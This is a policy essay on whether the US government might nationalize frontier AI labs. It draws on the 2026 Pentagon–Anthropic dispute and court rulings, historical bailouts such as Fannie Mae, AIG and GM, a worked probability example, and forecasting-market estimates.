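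Hegseth had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The first threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, and the second that it was unsafe to keep using it. He carried out only the second. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

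A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the Defense Production Act threat, said the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Ball told the same publication that the Pentagon seemed to want to destroy Anthropic's whole business.

The Pentagon had other suppliers available. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had apparently not restricted how the military used their models, and that the Pentagon was already planning to deploy Google's Gemini. The day after Hegseth met Amodei, Sam Altman began talks with the Pentagon, though he advised officials not to label Anthropic a risk.

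The Pentagon still found it hard to give up Claude. On March 4, five days after Hegseth's announcement, its negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreed language, according to a court filing cited in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). The military was using Claude extensively in the Iran war at the time. On March 6, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic launched Mythos in April, and if the June reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, adopted it after that order.

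### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. It won one case and lost the other.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under an older procurement law. She found unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026) and called the government's record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

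On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude a product if someone could "manipulate" it so that it stops working. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on a system "trapped in amber".

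In the economic theory's terms, the court had recognized Anthropic's residual control. Anthropic's staff train the next model, however carefully the Pentagon writes its contract. The ruling let the Pentagon stop using Claude and keep contractors from using it in military work, but it did not transfer that control to the Pentagon.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still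 open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has kept its two prohibitions, and in November investors bought its shares in the largest stock market debut on record. After nine months of pressure, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic but had not obtained Claude on the terms it wanted.

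### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

The government had more success when it wanted to stop something. In June 2026, it temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that officials gave no evidence or details of the reported way around the model's safeguards, and that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

The restriction came within weeks of an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to delay or restrict a frontier model. It expects the dispute to lead to a more formal review process with clearer legal powers.

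A lab that can't predict such decisions has a reason to consult officials before every major release. The government could gain a good deal of influence this way without passing a law or buying shares. But the evidence comes from a single temporary restriction, and much of what happened is still classified or in dispute.

### Partnership or coercion

Critics of the takeover forecast were right that the administration would not try to own Anthropic, even when the company's contract with the government failed. They were less accurate about why, because the contract did not give the government what it wanted, and officials turned to threats and a blacklist.

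Coercing one lab can also make the others more cooperative. After February 2026, any company negotiating with the Pentagon knew it might be punished for refusing. OpenAI and Google may have accepted the military's terms willingly, since both had been seeking defense work. But if Henderson's reading of the ruling is right, later agreements will be harder to describe as voluntary. A government that can punish refusal has less need to own a supplier, and its contracts become a form of soft nationalization.

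Officials could stop sales, restrict a model and drive away customers, but these threats could not make Anthropic agree to autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have changed the contract terms quickly, but the company's researchers might not have stayed to build a good model for those uses.

The Pentagon could accept Anthropic's refusal largely because it had other suppliers. The critics' case therefore depends more on competition among the labs than they usually acknowledge. The merger Aschenbrenner describes would end that competition and leave the government with no alternative supplier.

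### A need that no contract or order can meet

The objection that both parties prefer contracts and partnership fails if the government needs something from a lab that it can't buy or command, that no rival can supply, and that it could get by taking over the lab. If a rival can supply the same thing, officials can switch to that rival. If a takeover wouldn't produce it either, they gain nothing by owning the lab.

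A lab far ahead of its rivals might create such a need by refusing a military use. The government could try an order under the Defense Production Act, but jhallard describes how this might go wrong. In this scenario, officials obtain the model without the contract's restrictions, but it still refuses some requests because the lab trained it to. They demand a version without the refusals, and the lab replies that no such product exists and that the Pentagon can't specify it technically. It is unclear whether current law lets the government compel a company to make something new. Congress could change the law, but a reluctant lab could still do the work slowly and badly. A takeover would let officials appoint new managers, but this would help only if enough researchers stayed to work for them.

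A more likely reason for a takeover is that the government wants sole possession of a model. If a model were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, the government might not want any private company to have it, however cooperative. A contract could give the military a copy, but the lab would keep the original. A government order could go further and require the lab to store the model in a federal building and let only approved people use it.

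Even then, private directors would choose the people who ran the lab, and officials might have to wait until somebody broke a rule before they could act. Hart and colleagues think waiting is too dangerous with nuclear weapons. To act sooner, the government would need the power to replace a lab's leaders on suspicion, as it can replace a general, and that would be a formal takeover.

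## Whether the objections hold in a crisis

Forecasters can reply that all four objections describe ordinary politics, when Congress argues over spending and lobbyists have months to work on a bill, but that a takeover would come when officials were frightened. A president who would not nationalize Anthropic in a quiet year might try to in the week after an AI system shut down hospitals in several states.

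American politics has changed this quickly before. Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending within weeks in 2020, and in 2008 and 2009 a Republican and then a Democratic administration took control of some of the country's largest companies. These cases are good evidence that the government can find money in an emergency, but weaker evidence that it would take over a healthy AI lab, because the companies it took over were about to fail.

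### The Covid analogy

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner recalls his despair in early March 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects officials to underestimate AI in the same way until the threat is close, and then to respond crudely and on an enormous scale.

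He is right about the money. Congress passed four laws in seven weeks. The costs in the table are the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how much each law would add to federal deficits.

| Signed in 2020 | What the law mainly paid for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Vaccine research and public health | $8 billion |
| March 18 | Testing, sick leave and food aid | $190 billion |
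| March 27 (the CARES Act) | Payments to households, unemployment benefits and business loans | $1.7 trillion |
| April 24 | More small-business loans, hospitals and testing | $480 billion |

The total was about $2.4 trillion, or 11 percent of GDP. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0, and the president signed it two days later. The same share of GDP in 2026 would be about $3.5 trillion, enough to buy both Anthropic at its December 4 share price and OpenAI at the valuation it has been seeking.

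But the government hardly used the money to take over companies. Banks lent small businesses more than $500 billion under a federal guarantee, and the government later paid off most of the loans. Airlines received money for wages and gave the Treasury warrants for small stakes. Officials agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine and left the company to develop it.

The CARES Act set aside $17 billion for businesses critical to national security. The Treasury lent $700 million of it to YRC, a trucking company that carried freight for the military, and took nearly 30 percent of the shares. The company's own managers kept running it until it collapsed in 2023. Aschenbrenner's analogy therefore gives much more support to his prediction that Congress would fund an AI project than to his prediction that the government would lead one.

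Congress also had reasons to be generous in 2020 that it might not have again. The money went to households and businesses in every district, while a takeover would pay the shareholders of a few companies. The Treasury could also borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent in April 2020, so $3.5 trillion would have cost under $35 billion a year in interest. At the 4.1 percent that CBO forecast for 2026, the same debt would cost more than $140 billion a year.

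### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The financial crisis is a closer test, because the government did take over companies, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Congress created both, but private shareholders owned them. *The Ghost of Nightmare Past, Present, and Future*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Steers Center, reports that they backed more than $5 trillion of mortgages in 2008, nearly half of the American market.

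As homeowners defaulted, Congress passed a law in July 2008 that created a new regulator and let it put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, in which an outsider takes charge of a troubled company. The regulator did so in September. As conservator, it holds the powers of the managers, directors and shareholders, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. The Treasury promised to cover any amount by which the companies' debts exceeded their assets. In return, it received preferred shares, which are paid before ordinary ones, and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock at a nominal price.

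That same month the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against losses on mortgage debt. The Fed used an emergency lending power from 1932, so Congress did not vote on the rescue. The government demanded most of the company's shares and a new chief executive.

The takeover of General Motors (GM) took longer. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to rescue the car industry. President Bush then lent money to GM and Chrysler from a $700 billion fund that Congress had approved for financial institutions. The Obama administration forced out GM's chief executive in March 2009 and sent the company through bankruptcy, which left the Treasury as the majority owner.

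| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | AIG | General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Conservatorship under a new law | Emergency loan from the Federal Reserve in return for shares | Loans, then shares issued through bankruptcy |
| Federal money | $187 billion by 2012 | Up to $85 billion at first, later as much as $182 billion | About $50 billion |
| Share taken | Warrants for 79.9% | 79.9%, later 92% | 61% |
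| How long control lasted | Since September 2008 | Majority until September 2012, last shares sold that December | Majority until November 2010, last shares sold in December 2013 |

All of these were formal takeovers. The government gained the legal power to run Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it owned most of AIG and GM. The Bush and Obama administrations did this within a year, although both disliked the idea. Bush said he had "abandoned free-market principles to save the free-market system", and Obama said he had no interest in running GM.

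The rescues also show how little a government may have to pay for a failing company. AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, sued through his company, Starr, over the shares the Federal Reserve had demanded in return for its loan to AIG. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand them but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later rejected the claim altogether. Some shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won about $612 million from a jury, but the two companies had paid the Treasury more than $240 billion by 2018, according to the Steers Center.

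The owners had little leverage because their companies needed money immediately. Anthropic would not need the Treasury's help to survive a security emergency, so its shareholders could insist on the full market price.

### Higgs on powers that outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows mainly in emergencies and never shrinks all the way back. In a war or a depression, the public demands action. Officials could raise taxes and buy what they need, but taxes make the cost obvious, so they rely heavily on orders, price controls and conscription, whose costs are harder to see. When the emergency ends, officials give up many of these powers, but some agencies survive, along with the court rulings that approved them and the interest groups that benefit from them. Higgs thought the most important lasting change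 was in public attitudes, because people who have lived with a new power object less the next time.

Higgs cites the railroads as one example. The government took them over in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, but the law that returned them also gave federal regulators much more control over their rates and finances. His theory therefore predicts that authority will outlast an emergency, even if the government sells everything it bought.

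Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fit the theory best. The U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) still describes the government's relationship with them as "not expected to be permanent". It also records that neither Congress nor the regulator had acted to end the conservatorships, which have lasted 18 years. *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) describes how the latest attempt to release them failed.

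The terms of the rescue help explain why it has lasted. At first the companies owed the Treasury a 10 percent dividend, and they had to borrow from the Treasury to pay it. In 2012 officials changed the dividend to nearly all of the companies' profits, just before those profits soared. Officials have since let the companies rebuild their capital, but the Treasury's claim on them grows as they do, and it reached $360.3 billion in September 2025. Releasing the companies might also raise mortgage rates, and it would force politicians to decide who should bear the risk of a housing crash.

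AIG and GM are evidence against any claim that the government never gives up control of companies it takes over. In 2010 Congress also barred the Federal Reserve from lending to rescue a single company, as it had done with AIG. But the same law gave regulators a new power to seize and wind up failing financial companies, as Higgs would have predicted.

GM could sell cars without federal help once it had recovered, while the mortgage market still depends on federal backing. A lab with dangerous models might be more like Fannie Mae than GM, because the danger might not pass the way a recession does. After the Second World War, Congress kept atomic energy in government hands and did not let private companies own nuclear reactors until 1954.

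### What a security emergency would change

The Cairo Review identifies four events that could push the government toward taking over a lab:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example by making biological weapons much easier to develop
- officials learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- China achieves a breakthrough or finds a large source of computing power outside American controls.

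Suppose Chinese spies steal a model from an American lab and use it to attack hospitals. Congress would probably find the money to respond, since it can exempt emergency spending from its normal budget limits. But the lab would still be expensive to buy. The theft might reduce its value, but the price could rise if the attack convinced investors that the lab's technology was more powerful than they had thought.

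The industry would lose some of its political influence. A lab that had just lost a model to spies would struggle to argue that it needed no help with security, and voters would be paying attention. But officials would need the lab's engineers to explain what the stolen model could do. Unlike AIG in 2008, the company could also offer an alternative to a takeover. It could immediately accept federal guards, inspectors and security clearances, which might satisfy senators reluctant to vote for a takeover.

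Hostility to state ownership would probably weaken more in a crisis than the other objections. Congress set it aside after the September 11 attacks, when it federalized airport screening, and in 2008 President Bush defended the bank rescue as an exception to his free-market principles. Americans might still object to officials using a nationalized lab for domestic surveillance, which could lead to limits on what the lab does without preventing the takeover.

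The objection that the government prefers contracts and partnership could hold up better in an emergency than the others, because officials in a hurry use the powers they already have. In June 2026, for example, they restricted Claude Fable 5 without waiting for a new law. The Cairo Review points out that a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust law that nobody could resolve quickly.

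Congress can act within days, but designing a takeover is harder than voting for money. The Treasury asked for the $700 billion fund on September 20, 2008. The House rejected the plan on September 29 but approved a revised version, which became law on October 3, after the Dow Jones share index had fallen 7 percent in a day. That law gave the Treasury money and wide discretion. A law to take over a lab would also have to specify who ran it, how to pay its owners and whether its customers could keep using its models.

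The law behind the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took effect five weeks before the regulator used it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI labs, but it would have to do so in ordinary times, when the four objections are strongest. Without such a law, a president could act first and hope that Congress or the courts approved. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks in 1952 before the Supreme Court ruled against him. That might be long enough for officials to copy a lab's models, but probably not to build better ones.

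An emergency also would not force researchers to work for the government. The Constitution bans forced labor, although Congress can draft people into the armed forces. Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to accept "reduced freedom to leave". During the Second World War, federal rules similarly stopped many workers in essential industries from moving to better-paid jobs without permission. Such rules might keep a researcher from joining a rival lab, but they can't make anyone think hard about a problem. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared a German bomb, and an attack on American hospitals might persuade AI researchers in the same way.

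Resignations would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. In a footnote about whether a chief executive could seize power, Aschenbrenner assumes that AI will by then have replaced most of the labs' employees. If he is right, a government that took over a lab would need far fewer people to stay, and one of the best practical arguments against a takeover would weaken as AI improved.

### If the market crashes

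A takeover could also begin with an economic crisis. In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors gave up on them. They wrote that investors might do so because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The leading models are also similar, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

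They would split each company in two. A national laboratory would develop the models, and local or regional public utilities would run the computers, much as some cities run their own water systems. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. Researchers would earn civil-service pay and could leave if they were dissatisfied with it.

A crash would remove much of the objection from private capital. At a tenth of its December 4 value, Anthropic would cost about $217 billion, less than the Pentagon spends in four months. But a lab whose shares have fallen that far has probably lost customers or the prospect of new ones, so the Treasury would have to spend more to run it, even though it paid less to buy it. Schneier and Sanders put federal spending on all research and development at $200 billion a year, and the compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic together equal nearly half of that.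 Public labs could spend less by training fewer models, as Schneier and Sanders propose, but then they might fall behind private rivals.

The industry's size would also give the government a reason to step in. When technology companies make up a third of the stock market, a crash in their shares hurts pension funds and retirement accounts. In a small example from November 2026, Trump campaigned to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when asked whether the company's falling share price had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so", but added that the long term mattered more. Administration officials had spent a weekend planning the effort, according to *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026). Mollman reports that the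 shares rose more than 30 percent on the day Huang returned.

Still, the government could respond to a crash without owning a lab. It might rescue the lenders that financed the data centers, or let Microsoft or Amazon buy the failing lab. In 2008 regulators helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. Officials would have a stronger reason to take over a lab if the only serious bidder was foreign, or if every large technology company was in trouble at once.

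Some Democrats may also refuse to pay for a rescue. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges the party to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash, but only if they refuse to rescue the industry. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. A Democratic House that followed this advice might let a lab go bankrupt, or it might agree to a rescue only if the public owned the company afterwards, in which case anger at bailouts would help cause nationalization.

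By December 2026, investors had not rejected the labs as a group, and Schneier and Sanders admit they do not know when the crash they expect will come.

### If workers turn against AI

Palantir's Alex Karp expects pressure to nationalize AI labs to come from lost jobs. In June 2026 he said on the technology talk show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, according to Lichtenberg. He was complaining about companies that lay people off for ordinary reasons but credit AI because investors reward them for it. Karp said that an executive who boasts that AI let him fire two-thirds of his staff, when the real problem was a competitor, might as well sign up for Bernie Sanders's manifesto.

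If Karp is right, the claims that raise technology companies' share prices also turn people against them. The labs advertise AI that can do people's jobs, and other companies announce that it has replaced workers, so voters know to blame the labs. A smaller or less famous industry would attract less anger. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) already uses the threat to readers' jobs as an argument for nationalization.

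Job losses were still small when Karp spoke. Lichtenberg counts more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 by early June, with several companies citing AI. Even if all of those jobs were in the United States, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of the country's workforce. But employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20 percent from its 2024 peak. If employment fell that much among other office workers, many more voters would have a reason to listen to Sanders or Steve Bannon.

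But a formal takeover would not restore what those voters had lost. Sanders's stock fund would at least pay them dividends, and a law against replacing workers with AI might save some jobs. A federal lab that went on automating office work would do neither, and the president would get the blame. A backlash is therefore more likely to produce equity stakes, taxes and regulation than a takeover. If it did lead to a takeover, voters would probably want the government to slow AI down, while Aschenbrenner's project would speed it up.

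### Loans, contracts and temporary control

Critics of the forecast answer that even severe crises rarely end in lasting government ownership. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week. Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico later wrote that Roosevelt could have nationalized them without a word of protest. Instead a federal agency bought preferred shares in more than 6,000 banks and left private bankers to run them. In the 2008 crisis the government took over AIG, but it helped hundreds of other companies without taking them over. The Treasury invested in more than 700 banks, mostly through preferred shares without ordinary voting rights.

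The Cairo Review also expects AI labs to stay private, unless a sudden jump in AI capabilities changes the politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that neither part of Aschenbrenner's crash program had begun by May 2026. The labs had not merged, and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for AI. He called this verdict provisional because some of the forecast's deadlines had not passed.

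The critics' historical evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out temporary government control, and Aschenbrenner does not predict that the government will own the labs forever. If the government controlled a lab for four years, as it did AIG, it could be in charge from the start of the secure project he predicts until superintelligence arrived, and then sell all its shares.

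## How far the four objections together lower the odds

A crisis could weaken several of the four obstacles to nationalization at once. The chance of overcoming all four may therefore be higher than the tiny number we get by multiplying their four small chances, since that calculation is correct only if the obstacles are overcome for unrelated reasons.

### Why the obstacles do not simply multiply

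The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose each obstacle has a 30 percent chance of giving way by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them give way is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 percent.

Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a severe crisis. In a crisis, each obstacle gives way with a probability of 90 percent. Without one, the probability is 10 percent. The obstacles are independent within each case. Each one is exactly as strong overall as it was before:

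(0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30, or 30 percent.

But the chance that all four give way is now:

(0.25 × 0.9⁴) + (0.75 × 0.1⁴) = (0.25 × 0.6561) + (0.75 × 0.0001) = 0.164, or about 16 percent.

That is 20 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the crisis. The table repeats the calculation for three and five obstacles of the same strength.

| Number of obstacles | Chance that all give way if independent | Chance that all give way if a crisis affects them all |
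|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.7% | 18.3% |
| Four | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| Five | 0.2% | 14.8% |

Critics therefore gain little by adding objections that would all weaken in the same emergency, and would do better to show that one obstacle would survive it. If the preference for contracts had only a 30 percent chance of giving way in a crisis, the 16 percent would fall to 5.5 percent. That preference is a good candidate for such an obstacle, because frightened officials tend to use the powers they already have.

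In the example, a takeover almost never happens without a crisis, so its probability cannot be much higher than that of a crisis. A forecaster who thinks a takeover is more likely than not therefore has to think the same of a severe crisis. The 16 percent is also only the chance that nothing stops a takeover, and a president would still have to want one.

If one obstacle gives way, that can be evidence that the others will too. In the example, seeing one give way would raise the probability of a crisis from 25 to 75 percent, and the probability that all four give way to 55 percent. But this depends on why the obstacle gave way. The Trump administration took its stake in Intel without any emergency, so the weaker taboo on federal shareholdings is not a sign that Congress is about to fund a takeover.

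The example also leaves out events that could weaken one obstacle while strengthening another. A sudden leap in AI capabilities might frighten senators into voting for a takeover but also double the price of the lab. A crash in AI shares would make the lab cheaper but might persuade officials that the technology was less important than they had feared.

### Whether a takeover has to overcome all four

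Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle also assumes that a takeover must overcome all of them, but some routes avoid one or two. Donated shares, or temporary control by a federal administrator, would avoid most of the purchase price. In the market crash that Schneier on Security considers, the price would collapse and the owners might ask for help instead of resisting.

An extra route to nationalization adds more to the odds if its cause differs from that of the existing routes. If a security crisis is the only likely cause of a takeover, removing the money obstacle raises the odds in the example only from 16 to 18 percent, because Congress would probably have found the money anyway. But suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a leading lab runs out of money without a security crisis. If hostility to state ownership and the preference for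 contracts would each be overcome half the time in that case, this route would add 2.5 percentage points.

### What forecasters have estimated

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports the most careful estimate so far. Their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, held an online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants assumed that someone in the United States would build, by the end of 2035, an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led if officials could decide when development started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as they chose.

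The average answer was 34 percent, with experts averaging 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. Respondents were very unsure, and their 90 percent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent on average.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| A single private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
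| Nationalization of a private lab partway through | 4% |
| A single private lab under legal compulsion | 3% |

The figure for nationalization is low partly because the definition is narrow. A lab that the government bought before the project began would count as a government lab, while buying one after the model was finished would not count as a government-led project. A consortium could consist of private labs, government labs or both. The workshop's estimate for a formal takeover could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 22 percent.

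The participants gave all four objections as reasons for doubt, citing pro-market principles, public opinion, private lobbyists, tight budgets, and the ease of acquiring a model that a company has already built. Four of the eleven added that AI might advance too fast for the government to start a project in time. Critics of Aschenbrenner rarely list this obstacle, and a crisis might not remove it.

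*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also gives some support for linking the obstacles, because it suggests that a major national security shock could both make Congress much more willing to spend and make coercion politically possible. The participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, which implied a 59 percent chance of a government-led project if each category of innovation counted equally. They then raised their estimates a little but stayed well below 59 percent. None of the 35 cases involved nationalization partway through.

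Forecasting websites offer more recent figures. Metaculus combines its users' estimates and has asked about several degrees of control:

- Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* asks whether that group will be part of a nationalized organization.
- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any company or project before 2029.
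- Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees that lead* (2025) concerns only the top researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

Manifold users bet play money on markets with different criteria for nationalization. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires "direct managerial authority", while *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts either ownership or control. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate prices for "hard" and "soft" nationalization. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* lists another Manifold market but shows no criteria for it.

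On Kalshi, people bet real money on whether the government will take "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. The implied probability was 37 percent in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and later 40 percent, according to Octagon AI (2026).

| Site | What has to happen | Date of figure | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The first AGI comes from a nationalized organization | End of 2024 | 69 | 12% |
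| Manifold | Government control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | April 2025 | 84 | 30% |
| Metaculus | Compulsory security clearances for top researchers before 2028 | August 2025 | 60 | 40% |
| Manifold | Federal ownership or control of a major lab before 2029 | September 2025 | 9 | 23% |
| Manifold | "Hard" nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | September 2025 | 9 | 47% |
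| Manifold | "Soft" nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | September 2025 | 9 | 78% |
| Metaculus | Government control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
| Kalshi | "Operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 | June 2026 | Not given | 40% |
| Manifold | A top US lab nationalized by 2030 | June 2026 | 39 | 65% |

### How the definition changes the answer

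Suppose Anthropic signs a voluntary contract with the Pentagon to build a new model. Officials decide when training starts and stops, and they receive a copy of the model to use as they like. Federal liaisons with broad oversight powers work in the company's offices, and its researchers need security clearances. Investors still own all the shares, and their directors still choose the chief executive.

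At the workshop, this would have counted as a government-led project. On Manifold, it would count as soft nationalization, which requires federal measures in at least two of management, operations and finance. It would not be hard nationalization, because the government would have neither a majority of the shares nor comprehensive control. Kalshi's users could disagree about whether it was operational control. Aschenbrenner and his critics could both reasonably claim to have been right.

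On Manifold, a golden share and compulsory federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's own would be enough to count as soft nationalization. That low bar helps explain why the same small group of traders put it 31 points above hard nationalization. At the workshop, a government-led project of any kind was rated 30 points more likely than nationalization. Two people who quote 34 percent and 4 percent may therefore have the same future in mind but be using different definitions.

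### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Many of the market prices rest on very little trading. In Kalshi's market, only 419 contracts worth at most $1 each had changed hands. Two of the Manifold markets had nine traders each. Traders in one put hard nationalization by 2030 at 47 percent, while traders in the other put federal ownership or control before 2029 at 23 percent. The extra year can hardly explain the difference, especially since "ownership or control" is the looser test.

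Traders also react strongly to news. Manifold's price for government control of OpenAI rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the price partly measures his influence. In June 2026, the market price for the government taking a stake in OpenAI jumped from 14 to 64 percent within days. *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, published by Prediction Hunt, warned that statements, not signed legislation, had driven much of the rise. By early December, Trump had still not announced a stake.

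Markets did better at judging how much the Pentagon's blacklist would hurt Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the company's predicted value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Investors eventually valued the company at more than three times as much. But traders gave the designation only a 28 percent chance of surviving in court, and in September an appeals court upheld one of the two designations.

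The workshop and the Metaculus question with 111 forecasters deserve the most weight, because the workshop used careful definitions and the Metaculus question drew on the most people. Their estimates for government control in a broad sense fall between a fifth and a third, although they cover different periods and the workshop assumed that the AI system gets built. Formal takeover is less likely, perhaps around 10 percent. That is still far above the 0.8 percent that critics would get by treating the four objections as independent.

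### Aschenbrenner's predictions in December 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, so checking the ones that have come due can help show how much to trust the rest. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* quotes several, including $100 billion in annual AI revenue for big technology companies by 2025 or 2026. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists others, including a warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

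| Prediction | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment** | | |
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies | 2025 or 2026 | Met if OpenAI and Anthropic count, with a combined $105 billion a year by August |
| AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year | 2027 | Nearly met a year early |
| Companies train models on a computing cluster that costs over $100 billion | 2027 or 2028 | Still open, and on course |
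| **Government** | | |
| China obtains key AGI breakthroughs from American labs | Mid-2026 | Unknown, since a successful theft might stay secret |
| Alarm spreads in Washington | 2026 or 2027 | Partly met |
| The leading labs merge, and Congress appropriates trillions | Before or during the secure project | Not met |
| A core team works in a secure location with the government in charge | Late 2026, 2027 or 2028 | Not met, with two years left |

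Aschenbrenner's investment predictions have done well. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and capital spending on AI worldwide was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion cluster would use about 2.6 gigawatts. Dubach reports that Meta plans 7.5 gigawatts for one site in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner's prediction that big technology companies would each invest "many hundreds of billions" has been too high so far. Amazon, the biggest spender, planned about $220 billion for 2026.

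Specialists have begun to show the alarm he predicted. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of serving and former officials conducted between April and July 2026. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable.

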